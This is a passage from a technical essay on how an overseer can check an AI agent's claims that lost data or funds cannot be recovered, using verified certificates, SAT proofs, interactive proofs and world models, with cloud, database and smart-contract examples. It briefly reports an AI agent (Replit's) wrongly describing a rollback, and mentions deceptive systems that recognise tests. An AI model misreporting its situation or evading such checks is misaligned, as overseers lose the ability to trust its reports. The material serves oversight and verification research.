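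A pseudo-Boolean proof shows only that some constraints contradict each other. Someone also has to prove that the constraints describe the original problem correctly. Szeider did this in Lean for several puzzles and graph problems, but not for planning tasks. For planning, Traytel's Isabelle proofs cover the theory of lower-bound certificates, but the published abstract mentions no program that checks the certificates. His Isabelle proofs also don't carry over automatically to HOL4 or Lean, so an overseer cannot yet simply combine them with CakePB or PBLean.

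A verified solver would make certificates unnecessary. Behnke and colleagues proved in Lean that their version of A* finds a plan whenever one exists, so a verdict of "no plan" needs no further evidence. But their program considers every possible state and is practical only for tiny tasks. It took at least 18 minutes on a task with 14 variables and crashed on every task with 18 or more. Verifying a checker is far more realistic than verifying a competitive planner.

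### What the overseer still has to trust

Even a verified checker depends on other parts that could contain errors. The table combines the lists of these parts from Wang and Abdulaziz and from Pereira and colleagues.

| Trusted part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Parser for the task | It misreads an action, and the proof concerns a different task |
| Grounder, which turns action templates into concrete actions | It leaves out an action that would bring recovery |
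| Formal definitions | "Unsolvable" means something else in the theorem than in the overseer's question |
| Kernel of the proof assistant | It accepts a false theorem about the checker |
| Code generator and compiler | The program that runs differs from the one that somebody verified |
| Hardware and runtime software | The computer carries out a correct program incorrectly |

The grounder is often large and unverified. Suppose the model has one template for restoring a backup and the system has three backups, so the grounder should produce three actions. If it leaves out the only action that works, the solver can write a valid proof that recovery is impossible, and the checker will accept it.

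The tools for dead-state proofs use Fast Downward to ground the task for both the planner and the checker, so if Fast Downward wrongly omits an action, both will miss it. Nicodemus considers this reasonable for a first version but not for a fully verified checker. A verified grounder exists in Isabelle, but it may be hard to integrate into Lean.

The code that reads the certificate is less critical. If it misreads the certificate, the checker may reject a valid proof, but it cannot accept a false claim, because it still tests the misread certificate against the right task. The same applies to the programs that pass data to and from Wang and Abdulaziz's model checker.

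### Practical safeguards

An overseer can run two checkers and accept a proof only if both accept it. This helps most if different people wrote the checkers and they share little code. An independently written second checker would probably not have contained Helve's wrong identifier. But if both checkers receive the same grounded task, any error in it affects both, so the overseer should also ground the task with two programs and compare the lists of actions. The overseer can also run an ordinary planner on the task. If the planner finds a valid plan after a checker has accepted a proof that none exists, one of the trusted parts has an error.

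The overseer should also test each checker with deliberately false certificates. The database model has five actions, which form 2⁵ = 32 different sets. These give 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible claims that one set lies within another, of which 3⁵ = 243 are true. A test program could submit all 1,024 within seconds. A correct checker would reject the 781 false claims, while Helve with the bug would have accepted them all.

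Whole certificates need similar tests. A tester can take the valid certificate ¬db ∧ ¬backup and add to the model a rollback action that always restores the database. The certificate is now false, and a checker that still accepts it has a bug. The tests should include at least one false example for every kind of line that the checker compares with the model.

Finally, the overseer should limit the size of each certificate and the time and memory the checker may use. Otherwise, a hostile author could send a file that fills the memory or blocks the checker for days. Verifying the checker does not prevent this, as the crashes of Behnke and colleagues' verified planner show. If the checker crashes or reaches a limit, the overseer should treat the claim as unproved. Similarly, when LeanPlan's search uses up its permitted steps, it reports a failure and does not conclude that no plan exists.

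These limits matter more if the overseer accepts proofs written as Lean files. Such a file can contain code that runs while Lean processes it, so the overseer should open it only in an isolated environment without network access. A certificate in a fixed format contains only data, so it is safer when the author may be hostile.

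## What checking costs

An overseer who limits the checker's time and memory needs to know what resources an honest proof requires. The solver needs time to find the proof, somebody has to store and send it, and the checker needs time to check it. An overseer who keeps a proof that has already passed must also test whether it covers the agent's latest state. For the certificate ¬db ∧ ¬backup, all of this takes negligible time and space, but Eriksson's planning certificates averaged hundreds of megabytes.

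### Why some proofs must be long

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. It is in PSPACE if a program can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a planning task is solvable is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem is in PSPACE and a program can translate any other PSPACE problem into it in polynomial time.

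If every unsolvable task had a short certificate, meaning one of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, then the problem of deciding whether a task is unsolvable would be in NP. This problem is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether a task is solvable, because a program can swap its two answers without using more memory. A program could therefore translate any problem in PSPACE into a question about whether some task is unsolvable, and that task's certificate would prove a "yes" answer to the original problem. Every problem in PSPACE would then be in NP. Every problem in NP is already known to be in PSPACE, since a program can try all possible certificates one after another in the same memory, so NP would equal PSPACE.

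This argument applies to every possible certificate format, and also to plans. For example, a task can require the agent to raise an n-digit binary counter from 0 to its maximum one step at a time. The shortest plan then has 2ⁿ − 1 actions, which is about a trillion for 40 digits. But Wang and Abdulaziz point out that plans are usually short in practice, and that carefully designed certificates can be short for large classes of tasks.

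Nobody has proved whether NP equals PSPACE, although most complexity theorists expect the two to differ. AI systems have settled many old questions in 2026, so this could change. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture (P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, such as NP and PSPACE. On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow still listed P versus NP as open and expected no proof soon. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, was less sure and wondered whether a proof of P ≠ NP might come within days or a year.

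A proof that NP ≠ PSPACE would change little for an overseer, because it would only confirm the existing assumption that some true claims of impossibility have no short proof in any format.

### Polynomial but unaffordable

The checkers for inductive sets and dead-state proofs run in time polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate. But the certificate can be exponentially larger than the task, so checking can take time exponential in the size of the task. For example, a certificate that lists every state of a task with 40 variables, at 5 bytes per state, takes up about 5.5 terabytes, and even reading it once is very slow relative to the size of the task.

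The exponent in the checker's running time also matters. A checker that compares every line of a proof with every other line needs about 10¹² comparisons for a million lines. At a billion comparisons per second, that takes about 17 minutes. For ten million lines, it takes about 28 hours.

An algorithm can have a good growth rate and still be unusable in practice. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to decide whether a formula is satisfiable must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation, with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that this algorithm does no better than trying every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

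Checking can take longer than solving. The solver found the 63,000-line proof in 29 seconds, but PBLean took over three minutes to check it. For a puzzle about arranging pairs of numbers, Szeider reports 12 seconds of solving and 155 seconds of checking. Checking also has a fixed overhead, so PBLean took 0.84 seconds to check a proof of only 17 lines.

### What SAT solvers pay

SAT solvers face a similar theoretical limit. Unless NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof. Solvers still produce proofs routinely. The main track of the annual SAT competition has required them since 2016, according to *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026). Under the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a single wrong certificate disqualifies a solver.

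A proof in this field is a list of clauses, each of which follows from earlier ones, and it ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Take a formula with four clauses:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

The solver's first proof line, line 5, is the clause x with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true, and clause 2 requires y to be false, so x must be true. Line 6 is the empty clause with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 makes x true and clause 3 makes y true, which makes clause 4 false, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

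The older DRAT format has no hints, so the checker has to search for the clauses it needs at each step. The LRAT format includes hints. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) credits hints and other improvements with making checking faster than solving for the solver CaDiCaL. Planning certificates benefit from hints for the same reason.

The proofs can be very large. Some solvers in the 2014 SAT Competition exceeded the 100 GB storage limit on a single formula, according to the competition's *Certified UNSAT*. *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving* (Götz, Dörr and Schreiber, 2026) reports more recent proof sizes, measured on the 400 formulas of the 2025 competition. CaDiCaL had up to 5,000 seconds per formula on one core, and the parallel solver MallobSat had 300 seconds.

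| Solver and type of proof | Cores | Proofs | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL, one file | 1 | 156 | 0.5 GiB | 14.1 GiB |
| MallobSat, combined into one file | 768 | 152 | 1.2 GiB | 129.8 GiB |
| MallobSat, one file per solver thread | 768 | 155 | 33.4 GiB | 797.0 GiB |
| MallobSat, one file per solver thread | 3,072 | 154 | 128.4 GiB | 2,011.3 GiB |

Combining the files removes steps that the final result doesn't need, but one program must check the whole proof in sequence. With separate files, thousands of checkers can work in parallel. Each checks its own file and provisionally accepts any clause that came from another thread. The checkers then confirm that some thread derived each of these clauses. The largest proof, about 2 TiB, is for a formula with only 273 variables. MallobSat took 257.6 seconds to solve it, and the checkers took 127.1 seconds. Just reading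 a file that size on one machine, at 1 GB per second, would take 36 minutes.

The mathematical proof in Marijn Heule's *Schur Number Five* (2018) was roughly a thousand times as large, at 2 petabytes, and a formally verified checker accepted it.

Writing proofs hardly slowed the solvers down. On 768 cores, MallobSat found 156 formulas unsatisfiable when it wrote no proofs and 155 when it did. On 48 cores, the numbers were 141 and 136. Each of CaDiCaL's proofs took at most a few minutes to check. Many of Eriksson's planning certificates were no larger than these proofs, but their checker had to compare whole sets of states instead of following hints through a few clauses.

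Formal verification does not have to make a checker slow either. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a verified LRAT checker built by AI agents. On 64 proofs of 10 MB to 4.6 GB, it was as fast as a leading unverified checker on a single thread, and with eight threads it took 38% as long. It was also about eight times faster than cake_lpr, an older verified checker, on the 29 proofs both processed. But cake_lpr's guarantee covers the machine code that runs, while the new checker relies on an ordinary compiler. The timings come from one laptop that was also running other programs, so they are approximate.

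One way to reduce storage is to check each step as the solver produces it and then discard it. Tan, Schreiber and colleagues built a formally verified version of this method for parallel solvers, which takes less than 20% longer than unverified checking of the same kind, according to SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026). This suits an overseer who has to decide now and doesn't expect an audit, because nobody can recheck the proof afterwards. The other way is to write a repeated argument once, as a lemma, and apply it to different variables. *Apply All, Prove Once* adds such lemmas to DRAT and reports that nesting them can shrink proofs greatly. If the overseer's checker reads only ordinary DRAT, another program has to expand the lemmas first, which makes the proof longer again.

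### Small certificates for hardware

The certificates for hardware designs leave more of the work to the checker. They describe an inductive set without proving that it meets the conditions, so the file can be small, but the checker has to run a SAT solver, which is not guaranteed to finish in polynomial time.

So far this has worked well. In *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied the first competition that required these certificates. They found that the certificates were compact and that the winner outperformed the best earlier model checker, which did not produce certificates.

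An overseer could use the same arrangement for planning tasks. It makes sense when storage or bandwidth is scarce and the checker has time to spare. It is riskier if the file's author may be hostile, because a small file can contain a formula that keeps the SAT solver running until its time limit.

### Questioning the solver

A third approach avoids sending a long proof. In an interactive proof, the checker asks the solver questions that depend on random numbers. The solver may use unlimited computing power, while the checker runs in polynomial time and accepts a small chance of error. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, which Fortnow mentions in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), exactly the problems in PSPACE have such proofs. Every unsolvable planning task therefore has one, even if all its ordinary certificates are enormous.

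The basic technique is to replace logic with polynomials. Recall that restore needs both the backup and the key. Let a be 1 if the backup exists and 0 otherwise, and let b do the same for the key. The product ab is 1 exactly when restore can run, so the number of combinations in which it can run is

Σₐ Σ_b ab = 1,

where a and b each take the values 0 and 1. Suppose a dishonest solver claims that this number is 0. All calculations use remainders after division by a prime number, here 101.

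The checker first asks for the polynomial g(a) = Σ_b ab, in which only b has been summed. The correct answer is g(a) = a, which gives g(0) + g(1) = 1, but the checker will test whether that sum equals the claimed total of 0. The solver therefore has to send a different polynomial, such as g(a) = 0. The checker then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and asks the solver to justify g(5) = 0, which means Σ_b 5b = 0.

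This claim is also false, so the solver has to send another false polynomial. The true one is h(b) = 5b, but the solver sends h(b) = 0. The checker picks another random number, say 7. No sums are left, so the checker can calculate the true value, 5 × 7 = 35, itself. The solver's polynomial gives 0, so the checker rejects the claim.

With these answers, the solver would have gone undetected only if one of the two random numbers had been 0, a probability of just under 2%. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d values, so with n rounds and a prime q, a false claim passes the check with a probability of at most nd/q. For 300 variables, degree 3 and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, this bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The checker needs 300 rounds, whereas counting directly would require going through about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

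Planning tasks need one more idea, because a plan can be exponentially long. An agent can get from one state to another in at most 2ᵏ actions exactly when it can reach some halfway state in at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ actions and the final state in at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ more. A formula can cover both halves with a single "for each", so its length does not double with every halving. After n halvings, it covers every plan that a task with n variables could need. Further rules turn "there is" and "for each" into arithmetic, and extra rounds keep the polynomial degrees low.

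For decades this was only theory, because the solver's side of the known protocols was too slow to use even on small problems. *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) presents a protocol in which the solver uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs). Answering the checker's questions adds only a linear overhead to an ordinary BDD algorithm. The paper's tool, blic, handles logical formulas with "for all" and "there is", and was competitive with leading solvers on standard test problems. The checker's running time was negligible, and the probability of error was at most 10⁻¹⁰. Repeating the questions k times reduces this bound to 10⁻¹⁰ᵏ.

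Most SAT solvers do not use BDDs, so Czerner, Esparza and Krasotin looked for protocols that match other methods. Their 2024 paper, *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, gives one for Davis-Putnam resolution, an early procedure that removes one variable at a time. This is a first step, because modern solvers work differently.

An interactive proof spares an overseer from storing and reading a huge certificate, but the solver still has to find the answer. The solver also has to stay online, and it must not be able to predict the checker's random numbers. In the example, a solver that could predict 5 and 7 could send polynomials that are correct at those points and wrong elsewhere. For the same reason, people can rely on a saved record of the exchange only if they trust that the checker chose its numbers at random.

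### Checking a set once

A live agent changes its state with every action, and a new proof for each state would take a lot of computation. But only one of the three conditions on an inductive set involves the current state s, which is that the set contains s. A checker can test the other two in advance. The overseer then only has to test whether the agent's latest state is in the set. If it is, recovery from that state is impossible.

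To check whether a state belongs to a set written as a formula, the checker fills in the values of the variables. If the set is stored as a BDD, the checker follows one path, which tests each variable at most once. Checking a state against ¬db ∧ ¬backup takes two lookups, even in the model with 300 variables, where the set contains 2²⁹⁸ states.

The certificates for other claims work the same way. For the claim that the chance of recovery is at most λ, the overseer looks up x(s) and compares it with λ. For a budget, the overseer checks the state together with the amount spent so far. In the earlier example with a budget of $400, a state with a key but no database is in the set only if the agent has spent at least $200. If the agent has a backup and a key and has spent $200, no plan stays within the budget. If someone else supplied the key and the agent has spent only $100, the state is not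 in the set, and restoring the backup brings the total to exactly $400.

#### Which dead-state proofs allow this

Proofs about dead states need more care, because a state can be dead simply by being unreachable from the original starting state I. Three of the 11 derivation rules that Eriksson and colleagues list refer to the starting state: the forward and backward rules for the start, and the final step from "{I} is dead" to "the task is unsolvable". The solver can also refer to it in a basic statement.

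Suppose a proof reaches the line "S is dead" without mentioning the starting state I. If we replace I with any other state t and keep the same actions and goal, every basic statement in the proof is still true, because none of them depends on I. The derivation rules are valid for every task, so S is also dead in the task that starts at t. If t is in S, the starting state is therefore dead, and no plan leads from it to the goal. This holds for every t in S, so the overseer can treat S like a checked inductive set.

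A proof ending with "all goal states are dead" therefore always depends on the starting state. Otherwise, the argument above would show that no plan exists from a goal state, which is false because an agent in a goal state has already succeeded. Proofs from property directed reachability end this way. The overseer can still use them, because the states outside the planner's final layer form an inductive set without goal states. In the task without make_key, the final layer was db ∨ key, so the reusable set is ¬db ∧ ¬key. The solver only has to submit that set as a separate certificate.

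Alcázar and Torralba's method, which alternates forward and backward passes, is harder to convert. Its forward passes use the rule for the start, and later backward passes build on their results, so only a backward pass that comes before any forward pass is sure to give a reusable set.

There is an exception for proofs that do name the starting state. If the agent has moved from I to t using only actions in the model, then t is reachable from I. If t is also dead, the agent cannot reach the goal from it, because the route from I to t and a route from t to the goal would together form a plan. The overseer can rely on such a proof as long as a complete log shows that only modelled actions have changed the state. The proof no longer applies if, for example, somebody hands the agent a key.

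#### When the model changes

A checked set can also stay valid when the model changes. Removing an action cannot create a way out of the set, so it requires no new check. If the overseer adds an action, the checker has to test only that action, and if the goal changes, only the condition about goal states. In a model with 300 actions, testing one new action should take roughly 1/300 of the original time if the actions are similar. If the new action leads out of the set, as rollback would in the database example, the overseer has to discard the certificate and ask for a new one.

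### A budget for one action per second

Suppose an agent takes one action per second during an eight-hour day, or 28,800 actions. The model has 300 variables, and about 50 actions are available at any moment. Before the day starts, the solver gets 30 minutes and the checker gets 4 hours, which were the time limits in the first planning experiments. If both use all their time, preparation takes 16,200 seconds. That adds 0.56 seconds per action if the set lasts one day, or 0.02 seconds if it lasts 30 days.

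The live test is much faster. Following a path through a BDD takes at most 300 steps. If each step needs a slow memory access of 100 nanoseconds, one test takes 30 microseconds. Before each action, the overseer could test the current state and the 50 states that might come next, to see which actions would make recovery impossible. These 51 tests take about 1.5 milliseconds, which is 0.15% of the available second and adds up to about 44 seconds over the whole day.

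| Step | How often | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the set | Once per model | Up to 30 minutes |
| Checking the set | Once per model | Up to 4 hours |
| Testing one state | As needed | 0.03 milliseconds |
| Testing the current state and 50 possible next states | Every second | 1.5 milliseconds |

The time needed to check a state depends on the form of the set. If the set is an intersection of 10,000 BDDs, a state belongs to it only if it passes all 10,000 tests, which together can take 0.3 seconds. Testing 51 states would take about 15 seconds. The overseer would have to either test only the current state, spread the work over many cores, or have the solver produce a simpler set. A smaller set with a short description may be more useful than a complete one, even though it misses some unrecoverable states.

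A new proof for every action would not fit into this budget. PBLean takes more than 0.8 seconds to check even a 17-line proof, not including the time the solver takes to find it. In the first proof-carrying code experiments, the proofs for packet filters took a few milliseconds to check, but they covered only a few dozen instructions.

If the agent reports that it cannot recover from a state outside the checked set, the stored proof can't be used to check the report. The solver then has to start a new search, and if that takes the full 30 minutes, the agent could take 1,800 actions in the meantime. For the database, waiting may do no harm until the hosting company erases its last copy. The drone over the water had only three steps left, so a proof would have had to be ready before take-off to be useful.

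## When a valid proof is wrong about the world

A checker confirms that a claim is true in a model. If the model omits a real way to recover lost data, the checker can accept a proof that recovery is impossible even though somebody could still restore the data.

### The copy the hosting company kept

The agent is again in state {key}, with no database and no backup, and its certificate is ¬db ∧ ¬backup. Suppose the hosting company keeps a copy of every deleted database for 24 hours and restores it on request. The checker still accepts the certificate because none of the model's five actions involves the company, even though one support request would recover the database.

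The storage vendor Everpure has a retention period like this. Its *Recovering a Deleted VVol VM VMDK within 24 Hours* explains how customers can recover a virtual disk up to a day after deletion, even without snapshots or backups.

To correct the model, the overseer adds a variable, retained, which is true while the company still has the copy, and two actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
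|---|---|---|---|
| provider_restore | retained | db | – |
| expire | – | – | retained |

The action expire represents the end of the retention period, which comes whatever the agent does. The current state is now {key, retained}. The checker tests the old certificate against both new actions. It accepts expire, which changes neither db nor backup, and rejects provider_restore, which leads from {key, retained} to a state with a database. Because the checker tests one action at a time, its error message can identify provider_restore, so the overseer knows to call the company. No other certificate can pass either, because a one-action plan exists.

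After 24 hours, the state is {key}. The old certificate still fails, because it also covers states with a retained copy. But the solver can now submit

¬db ∧ ¬backup ∧ ¬retained.

In this set, `provider_restore` cannot run, and no action makes `retained` true, so the proof passes. The proof now depends on the copy being gone, which only the company can confirm.

### What a model may get wrong

A proof about a model holds in reality only if the model meets three conditions. Let w be a real situation and α(w) the state that represents it in the model.

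1. If anything that people or programs can do turns w into w′, then some action in the model leads from α(w) to α(w′), or the two are the same state.
2. If w counts as recovered, α(w) satisfies the recovery goal.
3. If the model marks α(w) as unsafe, w really is unsafe.

Suppose a real recovery passes through situations w₀, w₁, …, wₙ without doing harm. By condition 1, the model's actions lead from α(w₀) to α(wₙ) through the corresponding states. By condition 3, none of these states is marked unsafe, and by condition 2, the last one satisfies the recovery goal. The model therefore has a recovery plan. So if a proof shows that the model has no recovery plan, no real recovery exists.

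Wang and Abdulaziz proved a similar property for their translation of planning tasks into automata. Nobody can prove condition 1 for a hosting company in the same way, because there is no complete formal description of the company to compare with the model.

The model may include ways out that don't exist, but it must never omit one that does. Suppose the overseer has `drop_db` add `retained`, because deleting a database creates a retained copy, but forgets to require that a database exist. In the model, the agent can then delete a database that isn't there and ask the company to restore it. The checker rejects every certificate, and the solver returns the plan `drop_db`, `provider_restore`. The plan fails in practice, which shows the overseer that a precondition is missing. If the overseer had instead forgotten `provider_restore`, the checker would have accepted a proof whose conclusion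 was false, and the overseer might have let the 24 hours pass.

An overseer should therefore include any action that might exist and leave out any precondition that might not be needed. This applies to actions by the agent's own tools, the operators' administration console, the hosting company's staff and third parties, such as a former colleague with an old export on a laptop. Other people's actions should be included even if the claim is only that the agent can't recover by itself, because someone could give it a key. The grounder can also later drop an action that the overseer included.

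Taken to the extreme, this rule would block every proof, because someone might always have a copy. At some point the overseer has to stop adding actions and record an assumption next to the proof, such as "nobody outside the company has a copy".

People are more likely to notice a missing action if they know what blocks recovery. Sarwar and Ray argue that certificates suit automatic checking but may not explain much to a person, so their method names the first necessary step that is unreachable. Here that step is obtaining any copy of the data. The former colleague could respond to that explanation, but probably not to a file of clauses.

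#### Why caution works differently here

Safety engineers usually assume the worst, such as that the backup is corrupt, the restore fails and nobody answers the support line. This is sensible in a proof that an agent stays safe, because the model must not understate hazards. But in a proof that recovery is impossible, each of these assumptions removes a way to recover, which makes it easier to prove that recovery is impossible when it isn't.

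Marking a few extra states as unsafe makes a safety proof more demanding, but in a proof of impossibility it rules out recovery plans that the overseer would have accepted.

| Error in the model | Proof that recovery is impossible | Proof that no action leads to an unsafe state | Recovery plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| It includes an action that does not exist | Still valid | Still valid | May fail |
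| It leaves out an action that exists | May be false | May be false | Still works, unless someone else takes that action |
| It marks a safe state as unsafe | May be false | Still valid | Still works |
| It marks an unsafe state as safe | Still valid | May be false | May do harm |

"Still valid" means that if the checker accepts the proof, its conclusion holds in reality. But the error can prevent the solver from proving a true claim. Because the columns differ, an overseer may need a generous model for proofs of impossibility and a stricter one for recovery plans.

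### When nobody knows the exact state

So far the overseer has known the agent's current state, but often the observations fit several states. Suppose the overseer has confirmed that the agent has a key and that there is no database or backup, but nobody has asked the hosting company whether it retained a copy. The state could be {key} or, if the company did retain one, {key, retained}.

The proof must cover every state that fits the observations. If B is the set of these states, the checker tests B ⊆ S instead of s ∈ S for a single state s. The certificate ¬db ∧ ¬backup ∧ ¬retained covers {key} but not {key, retained}, so the checker rejects it until the company answers.

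The certificate mentions only db, backup and retained, so unknown values of other variables make no difference. The overseer has only these three values to confirm, and should do so with separate queries instead of relying on the agent, since Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback.

Some facts may be hard to confirm. *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning* points out that cloud customers have limited visibility of the systems they use and only indirect control over them.

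Uncertainty can also leave an agent without a reliable plan even though recovery is possible. Suppose the retained copy is in one of two data centres, the agent doesn't know which, and the company accepts only one restore request. Wherever the copy is, the right request would restore the database, so no proof that recovery is impossible can pass the checker. But neither request is certain to work. If the agent can first look up where the copy is, it can always recover the database by then sending the right request. A model for the claim "the agent cannot guarantee recovery" must therefore include every way the agent could learn something or change something. If the model omits the look-up, the checker could accept a proof of that claim even though the claim is false.

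### Which cloud actions can be undone

Cloud administration is a promising place to look for adequate models, because customers act through a fixed list of commands. *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2012) proposed an undo facility for such systems. An administrator sets a checkpoint, and if something goes wrong, a planner looks for a sequence of commands that returns the system to that checkpoint.

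Their follow-up paper, *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013), adds a check that administrators can run in advance. If the check succeeds, any sequence of the tested commands can be undone within the model. If it fails, it reports which commands cause the problem and why.

The model covers 35 commands from Amazon Web Services for virtual machines, disks, network addresses and other resources. The command that deletes a disk volume, for instance, requires the volume to be available and results in either its deletion or an unrecoverable failure. For each command, the checker goes through the relevant starting states and all possible outcomes, using a planner to search for a way back. Weber and colleagues checked all 35 commands in 11 seconds, running the planner on 1,330 problems. For this test they left out unrecoverable failures and replaced each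 deletion with a "pseudo-delete", which becomes permanent only when the administrator confirms it.

Weber and colleagues also had to decide what "undone" means. Starting a stopped virtual machine does not restore its old dynamic address, and no command restores a creation time. If the recovery goal included the creation time, a solver could correctly prove that a deleted machine cannot be restored, even though a working replacement would satisfy everyone. Such a goal breaks condition 2, so they let administrators choose which properties matter.

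#### A missing fact about stopped machines

Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, found two weaknesses in this check. To save time, the check assumed that all variables unrelated to a command were false. It could therefore miss a state in which the command cannot be undone, and wrongly report that the command is always safe.

The second weakness led to false claims of impossibility. A stopped machine never has a network address, but one version of the model left this fact out. The check therefore included the impossible case of a stopped machine with an address. It found no way to return to that state once the machine had been started, so it reported that starting a machine could not be undone. Weber and colleagues had expected administrators to add such facts by hand.

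Daum and colleagues instead use a contingent planner, which can make observations and choose its next action based on them, to search for one plan that works from every possible outcome. Before planning, their program looks for facts that hold in every reachable state, such as the one about stopped machines. The program classified all 35 commands correctly with either version of the model, in under 16 seconds each, compared with about 3 seconds for the older tool.

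It also tests a weaker property, whether the agent can return to a state where everything that was true before is true again. The command that creates an autoscaling group, which adjusts the number of machines automatically, passes this test even though it cannot be undone exactly. The weaker property is usually enough for recovering lost data.

The program did less well on standard planning problems. In one set of tasks about rearranging genomes, every action can be undone in every state that can occur. The program still reported that many actions could not always be undone, because it did not rule out all the impossible states. Such a report may therefore concern a state that never occurs, and it is not evidence that an agent is stuck now.

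#### What these models leave out

Both groups modelled the commands available to the customer. Daum and colleagues justify this by noting that other tools, such as web consoles, use the same commands. These commands are a good description of what an agent with a customer account can do, but they don't cover the provider's own staff, who may have other means. A model that is right for one provider can also be wrong for another. Weber and colleagues treat deleting a virtual disk as a total loss, but Everpure's customers have a day to reverse it.

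AI agents also use many tools at once, each with its own limits. Vault Operator, an agent for the note-taking program Obsidian, has an undo function that restores files but cannot reverse a database write or an email sent through another tool, according to *Checkpoints and undo* in its documentation. An overseer would have to learn the limits of every tool and work out how the tools affect one another.

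*Reversibility and Reachability in HTN Planning* (Med, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must follow set procedures, which break each task into an ordered list of smaller tasks. It shows that deciding whether such an agent can undo an action is as hard as planning itself, which takes exponential time in the worst case. This type of model also excludes everything outside the procedures, so a proof that no procedure leads to recovery does not show that recovery is impossible for a real agent that can improvise.

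### Funds locked in a smart contract

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. Only the program's functions can move that money, and anyone can read the code and the current balances. The overseer can therefore get the list of actions from the code and the current state from the blockchain, and has little left to model.

Take a contract that holds 10 coins and has two functions. Anyone can call deposit, but withdraw requires the owner's signature. The owner has mistakenly transferred ownership to address 0, for which nobody has a signing key, and no function can change the owner again. The certificate is

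owner = 0 ∧ balance ≥ 10.

The function deposit only raises the balance, and withdraw cannot run without the signature, so the 10 coins are locked. Something similar happened on Ethereum in November 2017, when a user destroyed shared code that many Parity wallets relied on, leaving more than 500,000 ether stuck.

Even this proof depends on assumptions about the world, including that nobody guesses a signing key that works for address 0. Ethereum addresses have 160 bits, so a random key has about a 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹ chance of working. At a trillion guesses per second for a century, the chance of success is about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. Strictly speaking, the overseer should ask for a proof that the chance of recovery is tiny, not that it is zero.

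The other assumption is that the network's rules stay the same. In 2016, an attacker took a large amount of ether from a contract called The DAO. Most of Ethereum's participants then adopted new rules that moved the money so that investors could reclaim it, although no function of the contract allowed this. A model based on the code alone would not have included this way of recovering the money.

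### Can anyone model the rest of the world?

Researchers disagree about how far such models can extend beyond software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving powerful AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the risk.

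They argue mainly that tests cannot provide enough confidence. Testers can miss serious failures, and a deceptive system might recognise that it is being tested. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects that matter for safety and, where feasible, to overestimate them. This agrees with condition 1, except that for a proof of impossibility the model must cover every possible rescue instead of every possible harm.

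*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, names two critiques as the most substantive. One is Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, in which he objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into studying specific threats directly.

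In the other critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things. Even with such rules, it would be hard for software to obtain accurate enough models and data. Dickson therefore advises extreme scepticism about claims of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

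The retained copy is an example of Hatfield-Dodds's objection, since the proof was correct and the model was wrong. But an overseer deciding whether to give up on a database has to list the possible ways out anyway. A proof adds the assurance that no combination of the listed actions works, which is hard to establish by hand. The value of this assurance depends on how complete the list is. For a smart contract, the list can be nearly complete, and for a cloud account it can cover what the customer can do. If recovery depends on whether a support engineer will make an exception, the list is little more than a guess. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that world models must also cover the social and mental worlds, which would be necessary here and is much harder.

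Learned models might reduce the work. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings in a form that other programs can analyse, and cites research in which the model's error can be measured. A small average error is not enough for a proof of impossibility, because an agent that has never seen anyone use the company's restore service could learn a model that is excellent except that it leaves the service out.

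#### What ARIA is funding now

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting these ideas into practice with a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. According to the current programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the first version was meant to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

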